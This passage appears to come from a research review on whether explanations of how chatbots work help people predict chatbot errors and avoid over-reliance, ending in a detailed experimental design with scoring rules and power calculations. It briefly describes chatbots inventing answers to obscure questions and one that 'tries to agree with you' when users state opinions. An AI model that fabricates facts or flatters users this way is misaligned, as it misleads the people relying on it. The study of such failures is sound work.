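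On this account, many earlier experiments found no benefit because the explanations they tested did not save users any work. Checking an AI's argument about a reading passage takes about as much effort as answering the question oneself, and adding up the calories in a list of ingredients is not much easier than estimating them from a photograph of the meal.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with a simulated AI that helped people find the exit of a maze.

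| What the researchers varied or measured | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the maze | 340 | Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes and reduced it in harder ones |
| Difficulty of the explanation (two studies) | 340 and 286 | Over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to use |
| Payment for a right answer | 114 | Over-reliance fell as the payment rose |
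| Money value people placed on explanations | 76 | People valued explanations more when they were easier to use or the maze was harder |

The paper reports 731 participants in total, fewer than the sum of these samples, so some people must have been counted in more than one study. The five results are all in the same direction, but they are therefore not all independent. General wariness could also reduce over-reliance, but it would not easily account for explanations helping in hard mazes and not in easy ones.

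A little arithmetic connects these results with the less encouraging ones. Suppose a right answer is worth V to a user, who thinks that the AI is right with probability p. Checking always reveals the right answer and costs her effort worth k. If she relies on the AI, she can expect pV. If she checks, she gets V − k. Checking is therefore worthwhile when:

k < (1 − p)V

An explanation can lower k by making the answer easier to check, but it can also raise p by making the AI seem more reliable. Here is what a user might do if a right answer is worth 50 cents to her.

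| Explanation | How often she thinks the AI is right | Most she would spend on checking | Cost of checking | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10 cents | 15 cents | Relies |
| Makes checking cheaper | 80% | 10 cents | 5 cents | Checks |
| Reassures her | 95% | 2.5 cents | 15 cents | Relies |
| Does both | 95% | 2.5 cents | 5 cents | Relies |

The last row may describe what happened with the job applicants. Explanations of the scores could have made the CVs easier to check, but they might also have made the algorithm look more competent, and that could have outweighed the benefit of easier checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention that trust also influences people's choices but did not study it, so their experiments can't show how often increased trust cancels out that benefit.

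Mazes also suit their argument unusually well, because anyone can check a route by following it to the exit. Users can seldom check a chatbot's explanation of an obscure fact so easily. If the chatbot invents a dissertation title and adds the university, year and a summary, the user has more to verify, and the added details may be invented too.

### What the user needs to be able to check

Users usually receive a purpose-based or training-based explanation before they have a specific answer to check, and it applies to the whole system. It can still make checking worthwhile if it shows them where to focus.

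Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and 8 of its 10 errors fall among 20 questions on obscure facts. A right answer is again worth 50 cents, and looking one up takes effort worth 8 cents. A user who knows only that the chatbot is wrong one time in ten would gain an average of 5 cents from each check, which is less than the effort is worth, so she checks nothing and accepts all 10 errors. A user who can recognise the obscure questions would gain an average of 20 cents from checking each of those, and about 1 cent from checking each of the rest. She checks only the 20 obscure answers and catches 8 of the 10 errors.

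"It was trained in a way that rewards guessing" and "It wants to give you an answer" do not help her do this, because each applies equally to all 100 questions. Either might lower her trust overall, and if she became wary enough to check everything, she would spend 8 dollars to avoid 5 dollars' worth of errors. A helpful explanation would give her a condition that is true of only some questions and that she can recognise for herself. A training-based explanation can do this by pointing to how little people have written about a fact. A purpose-based one can do it too: "It tries to agree with you, so be careful when you have already told it your opinion." Both explanations would have to be true of the chatbot she is using.

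*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* describes a 2014 project by Bansal and colleagues in which a program wrote descriptions of the conditions under which an image-recognition system was likely to fail. They judged each description by how accurately people could use it to predict failures. This is the right test, but it needs many more people than the handful the review mentions.

An explanation does not improve people's judgement just because it is about a single case. The explanations of individual applicants' scores still made people follow the bad scores more closely. Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations of single outputs, along with a much simpler signal. Participants used eight facts about a person in the 1994 American census, such as age and occupation, to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. In the first experiment, with 72 people, some participants saw how many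 times out of ten the model was right about similar individuals.

These confidence figures helped people rely on the model more when it was more likely to be right, even when they had to decide whether to hand it the case before seeing its answer, a task close to predicting failure. In a second experiment, explanations of how each fact contributed to the model's answer had no noticeable effect on this calibration. The researchers had hoped that readers would recognise an uncertain case because no single fact stood out, but readers have to know what a normal case looks like to notice that.

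The confidence figures gave case-by-case information about the model's performance, without reasons. They also did not improve final decisions on their own. Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowing when a model is likely to be wrong helps only if the person knows something the model does not. Participants had little to add to the census data. Someone who doubts a dissertation title is better placed because she can look it up in a library catalogue.

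## Designing an experiment that compares the two fairly

A fair comparison would describe the same chatbot behaviour to both groups and vary only the reason given for it. Suppose one group reads a purpose-based explanation, "It wants to help you", and another reads a training-based one, "It invents answers about obscure facts, because its training text contains little about them". If both groups then predict which questions the chatbot will get wrong, the second will probably do better, if only because the words "obscure facts" reveal many of the answers. A purpose-based explanation that included the same detail, "It invents answers about obscure facts, because it wants to help you", might have worked just as well.

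This problem, known as leakage, is common. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) counted an explanation as leaking if a program could work out the system's answer from the explanation alone, without the question. By this measure, about 85 per cent of human-written explanations leaked for one set of common-sense questions, and about 97 per cent for a set of problems on whether one sentence follows from another. To correct for this, the paper calculates how much explanations improve predictions separately for leaking and non-leaking cases, then averages the two results. This method suits explanations of single answers. A general explanation of a chatbot covers every question at once, so researchers do better to control how much it reveals about the system's answers when they write it.

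### Four explanations and three controls

They can do this by crossing the form of the explanation with failure information. Some people read about the chatbot's purpose and others about its training, and half of each group also reads a sentence about where it fails. For the obscure question, the four texts might be:

| | Without failure information | With failure information |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "This chatbot wants to help the people who use it. When someone asks for a fact, it tries to give them an answer so that they do not leave with nothing." | The same text, followed by: "It often invents answers to questions about facts that few people have written about, such as the title of a little-known researcher's dissertation." |
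| Training | "This chatbot learned patterns from a huge body of text. Developers then tested it on factual questions, giving it points for right answers and nothing for saying it did not know." | The same text, followed by the same sentence about invented answers. |

The two reasons are equally long, and both imply that the chatbot tends to answer, but neither mentions mistakes. Suppose the added sentence raises correct predictions from 60 to 68 per cent after either reason. A researcher who compared only the purpose reason without that sentence and the training reason with it would find an eight-point advantage for training-based explanations, all of it due to the added sentence.

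Giving both groups the same sentence about the weakness might remove the advantage of causal explanations, which are arguably good at pointing to weaknesses. The shorter texts can be used to test this. If knowing about training helps people work out the weakness for themselves, readers of the shorter training text should predict better than readers of the shorter purpose text.

Lombrozo and Gwynne warn that nobody can write a mechanistic and a functional explanation that differ only in type, so the texts will still not match perfectly. Researchers could give everyone both sets of facts and vary only the emphasis, as in the narp experiment, but that would not test which facts to give people, which is the practical question. It is simpler to write several versions of each text, so that the result does not depend on the wording of a single version.

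The texts also have to be true of the chatbot in the experiment. Researchers can check the failure sentence by testing the chatbot. The account of its training is harder to check unless the developers have published one, so a model with well-documented training is a better choice. Researchers who doubt that chatbots want things could write "acts as if it wants to help", though this may weaken the purpose-based explanation.

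Three more groups make the results easier to interpret. One reads performance information, such as a sentence saying that testers checked the chatbot's answers to several hundred questions, followed by the same failure sentence. If this group predicts as well as those who also read a reason, the reason added nothing. A record with numbers, such as "right on 8 of 10 well-known facts and 2 of 10 obscure ones", would be a stricter comparison because it is more precise than the explanations. With enough participants, researchers could include both.

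Another group reads an irrelevant text of the same length, such as how to open the chatbot in a browser and change the font size. The last group reads nothing. Researchers need both groups because almost any explanation may raise trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of 213 people, trust rose whether the explanation used pictures, rules or ordinary language, and the three formats did not differ significantly. If the researchers had tested only one format against no explanation, they might have credited that format with the whole effect.

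Explanations can raise trust even when they contain no useful information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews experiments with these "placebic" explanations, which only sound like reasons. In one, they raised trust in a system recommending healthy choices as much as real explanations did. In another, they made people agree more with an AI's classifications. But one experiment found the effect only when people thought the explanation came from a human.

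Researchers should also check that participants took in the explanation they read, but only after the predictions, because the check might prompt participants to use it. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) describes one way to do this. Students explained in their own words why language models produce false or strange text, before and after lessons on how models are trained. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had searched the web badly, fell from 37 to 10. Researchers can use such answers to check whether participants absorbed an explanation, but not whether they can predict failures with it.

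### Choosing the questions

Before recruiting anyone, researchers need to run each question more than once to learn which ones the chatbot fails, because many models choose their words partly at random. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found that small models often gave different answers when asked the same multiple-choice question again. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, even a perfectly informed user can do no better than chance at predicting whether it will get that question right.

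One solution is to run a current model ten times on each question, with web search off, and keep only the questions it gets right at least nine times or wrong at least nine times. The wrong answers can differ. Kalai and colleagues got different birthdays from DeepSeek, but a prediction of failure would have been correct every time. This filter removes borderline questions, so the rest will probably be easier to predict than everyday ones. Researchers should also record the model's exact version and the test date.

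Researchers need a separate rule for counting abstentions, because "I don't know" is not a correct answer but does not mislead anyone. The benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, one possible source of questions, already counts abstentions separately. A simple test of failure prediction could leave out questions on which the chatbot usually abstains.

*PhantomBench* (2026) offers another source of questions, about invented concepts. Any description of an invented concept is false, so researchers don't need a reliable answer to check against, which may be hard to find for a rare but real concept. Models behaved much the same with invented concepts as with rare ones. But participants might believe the concepts are real, so researchers would have to tell them afterwards that they are not.

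The set should include kinds of question that no explanation mentions. With 30 questions, it might look like this:

| Kind of question | Chatbot fails | Chatbot succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts, which the failure sentence mentions | 8 | 2 |
| Well-known facts | 2 | 8 |
| Puzzles about shapes and directions, which no text mentions | 5 | 5 |

Someone who applies the failure sentence perfectly will make 16 correct predictions on the 20 factual questions. On the 10 puzzles, she will average 5 if she guesses and get exactly 5 if she predicts failure every time. Her total is therefore about 21 out of 30, or 70 per cent. An average above 5 on the puzzles would mean that people had learned something more from the explanation. If they predicted more failures there without becoming more accurate, they had only become warier.

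If the chatbot gets half the test questions wrong, no one can score well by always giving the same prediction. However, current chatbots are wrong much less often on most everyday questions, so a sensible participant might expect too few failures. Researchers can avoid this by telling every group that the questions were chosen so that the chatbot gets half of them wrong.

Researchers should also avoid questions that nearly everyone already expects the system to get right. Raux (2023), in *Human learning about AI performance*, dropped one comparison partly for this reason when planning an experiment on how people predict ChatGPT's performance in mathematics. People already gave ChatGPT an over 90 per cent chance of solving easy problems, so seeing it succeed could hardly raise their expectations.

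### Paying for honest predictions

Participants see each question without the chatbot's answer and state the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the chatbot will fail. When researchers need a yes-or-no prediction, they count a figure above 50 as a prediction of failure. Thirty judgements are a reasonable number for one session. In the study by Vafa and colleagues, participants each made 15 pairs of judgements after two comprehension checks. They typically finished in 12 minutes.

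Many tests of this kind include a learning phase. *ConSim* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which people read about the system, study examples of its output and then predict its output on new cases. An experiment on explanations should leave out the examples, and should not tell participants whether they were right until they have made all 30 predictions. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people with a reasonable grasp of the original language came to understand a translation system's errors better just by using it. Feedback could similarly let the group without an explanation catch up with the others.

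Payment gives participants a reason to think about each question, but a poorly designed scheme will reward exaggeration. Suppose a participant believes the chatbot has an 80 per cent chance of failing, and she earns one cent for every percentage point she gave to the outcome that occurs. Honestly reporting 80 would earn her 80 cents if the chatbot fails and 20 cents if it succeeds, an average of 68 cents. Reporting 100 would earn her an average of 80 cents, so she can expect to earn more by claiming to be certain.

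A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which honesty has the highest expected reward. The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui introduced in 2013 in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, does this with a lottery for a fixed prize. If the participant's stated chance of failure is *q*, she wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the chatbot fails and 1 − *q*² if it succeeds. For someone whose real belief is 80 per cent, this gives:

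| Stated chance of failure | Chance of the prize if the chatbot fails | Chance of the prize if it succeeds | Overall chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The last column comes from weighting the two before it by 0.8 and 0.2. In general, if her real belief is *p*, her overall chance of winning is:

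1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

She cannot change the part that depends only on *p*. The last term is zero when she reports her real belief. Otherwise, it lowers her chances by the square of the difference between her report and her belief, as in the Brier score. Because the prize is fixed, she does best by reporting honestly whether she avoids risk or seeks it.

People do not always respond as the theory predicts. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the probability of an event and then paid them to report it back. When the screen showed the chances of winning for each possible report, 41.5 per cent of reports were false. When students knew only that honesty gave them the best chance of winning, 21.7 per cent were false. The false reports in the first group tended towards 50 per cent. This is tempting because, as the table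 shows, moving a report from 80 to 70 lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point but greatly raises the chance of winning if the less likely outcome occurs.

This tendency could hide a real benefit of an explanation. Danz and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which men had been more overconfident than women, and found the gap only when participants did not see the payoff details. Similarly, people who had learned which questions are risky might report 60 per cent when they believed 80, and would then look much like people who had learned nothing.

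Researchers should therefore tell participants that honest reports give them the best chance of the prize, and give the formula only to those who ask. In the group that wasn't shown payoff details, only one of 60 students asked for it. Paying for accuracy may not help online, where this experiment would probably take place. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found larger errors with the binarized scoring rule than when they asked people for their beliefs without paying for accuracy. A pilot study could compare the two methods before the main experiment.

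Paying participants for correct answers also gives them a reason to cheat. *ChatBench* (2025) tried a small bonus for correct answers and reports a concern that participants would look the questions up on Google or ask ChatGPT. In a prediction task, a participant could paste the question into the chatbot and see what it does. Researchers can make this harder by not naming the model and by setting a time limit. They can also ask participants afterwards whether they looked anything up, and promise that an honest answer will not affect their pay.

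### Measuring reliance without encouraging it

An experiment that only collects predictions would not show whether people act on them. To measure reliance, researchers have to show participants some false answers, and a reassuring explanation may make these easier to believe, much as it made the students in the soldier experiment trust an unreliable aid. The reliance questions should therefore come after all the predictions, so that the chatbot's answers cannot affect the predictions. However, participants who have just considered 30 possible failures may be unusually suspicious. An extra group that skips the predictions would show how much this matters.

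This block can use new questions and a lower failure rate. A fictitious assistant that is wrong half the time, like Theta, is much less reliable than most chatbots people use. Someone who trusts it as they would a normal chatbot will therefore appear to trust it too much. If the assistant in this block gave 5 wrong answers to 20 questions, it would be right 75 per cent of the time. Each question should offer two possible answers, because few people could supply a dissertation title themselves.

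Participants choose an answer, see the chatbot's, and then make a final choice, as in the hotel-review experiment. However, asking for a first answer changes their behaviour. It is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ways of showing people an AI's suggestions. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and decided which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

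| When the AI was wrong about the ingredient | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but did not remove it, and people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. On a stricter measure, which also required people to choose the best replacement, the rate at which people followed the AI's wrong suggestions fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, which could be chance. People also tended to trust and like the AI less in the conditions where they resisted its mistakes better, so a researcher who picked the most popular design might pick the one with the most over-reliance.

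An experiment that asks participants for their own answer first may therefore find less over-reliance than occurs in ordinary use. The comparison between explanations is still fair because every group answers first, but this forcing might make people read the explanations more carefully and so exaggerate their benefits. Researchers can check by showing a random half of participants the chatbot's answer straight away. The size of the effect of forcing will vary with the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

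No participant should leave the experiment believing a false answer that could hurt them. This rules out questions about medicines, legal rights or a participant's own money, even though over-reliance matters most there. Politically charged questions are also a poor choice because corrections may not work. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, showed people false claims about COVID-19, which raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. After a standard debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than among people who had never seen the claims. Standard debriefings worked better on harmless myths, such as toilets flushing in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

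Even for harmless facts, a general notice that "some answers were false" is not enough. Clayton's team had much more success when they gave a detailed correction right after the final measurements and made participants tick a box confirming they had seen false information. In the chatbot experiment, each participant should see every false answer from the reliance block beside the correct one. The debriefing should also explain that the researchers picked questions the chatbot gets wrong, since participants might otherwise conclude that chatbots are much less accurate than they are.

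A second test a week or more later can show whether the corrections lasted. Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, contacted 1,547 people a week after showing them fake news stories and correcting each one. Participants believed the stories less than they had at first and were less likely to accept new fake stories. Every participant had received the corrections for ethical reasons, so the study had no uncorrected group for comparison.

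Researchers could ask new questions in the same session to test whether the benefits of an explanation last. But the debriefing complicates this, because corrected answers show everyone where the chatbot fails. A cleaner test would need extra participants who only make predictions in the first session. They could learn the results after the second session, because they would have seen no false answers that needed correcting sooner.

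### How many people and how many questions

Suppose people without an explanation predict correctly 60 per cent of the time, and researchers want to detect an improvement to 64 per cent. They accept the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

Scores vary partly because some people are better at the task than others. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.06, or six percentage points. Luck also affects each person's score on 30 questions, so the variance of a score is:

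0.06² + (0.6 × 0.4) / 30 = 0.0036 + 0.0080 = 0.0116

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.108. The number of people needed in each condition is then:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.108 / 0.04)² ≈ 114

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from their own data, and a small correction for this brings the number needed to about 116 people per condition. The seven main conditions would need 812 people, which is feasible, since Raux planned for 1,000 to 1,100. The extra groups for checking reliance and lasting effects would require more people.

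To test whether the choice between purpose and training matters more when people also read the failure sentence, researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own uncertainty. Detecting a four-point gap between these differences therefore takes about twice as many people in each of the four crossed conditions as detecting a four-point gap between two conditions.

The calculation treats the 30 questions as fixed, so a positive result would apply only to those questions. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* points out that ordinary power calculations ignore the variation between sets of materials. An explanation might make users' predictions much better for questions about dissertation titles but worse for questions about birthdays, and the 30 questions could happen to include many about titles and few about birthdays. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy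 in task fMRI* discusses the same mistake in brain imaging, where researchers draw general conclusions from a handful of pictures or words.

Suppose an explanation improves predictions by 4 points on average, but its benefit varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 points. With *n* people per condition and *m* questions, the variance of the estimated benefit is roughly:

2 × 0.0116 / n + 0.10² / m

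Adding more people reduces only the first part. The table gives the approximate power to detect the benefit across all questions of the same kind when each person answers 30 questions drawn at random from the pool.

| People per condition | Questions in the pool | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 116 | 30 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 56% |
| Unlimited | 30 | 59% |
| 116 | 100 | 64% |
| 232 | 100 | 81% |

With 30 questions, no number of people would be enough for 80 per cent power. Adding questions to the pool doesn't lengthen the task for participants, since each still answers 30, but researchers have to find the extra questions and run the model on each one. A large total number of observations does not guarantee enough people and enough questions. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for studies of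 reaction times, for example from 40 people and 40 words. The design with 116 people and 30 questions has 3,480 and would still fail to detect the benefit more than half the time.

*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends repeating an experiment with new materials as well as new people, and often more of them, because the old materials may have produced the original result. Similarly, researchers who test a single chatbot have a sample of one, and would need to repeat the experiment with several models to learn whether an explanation helps people predict chatbots in general.
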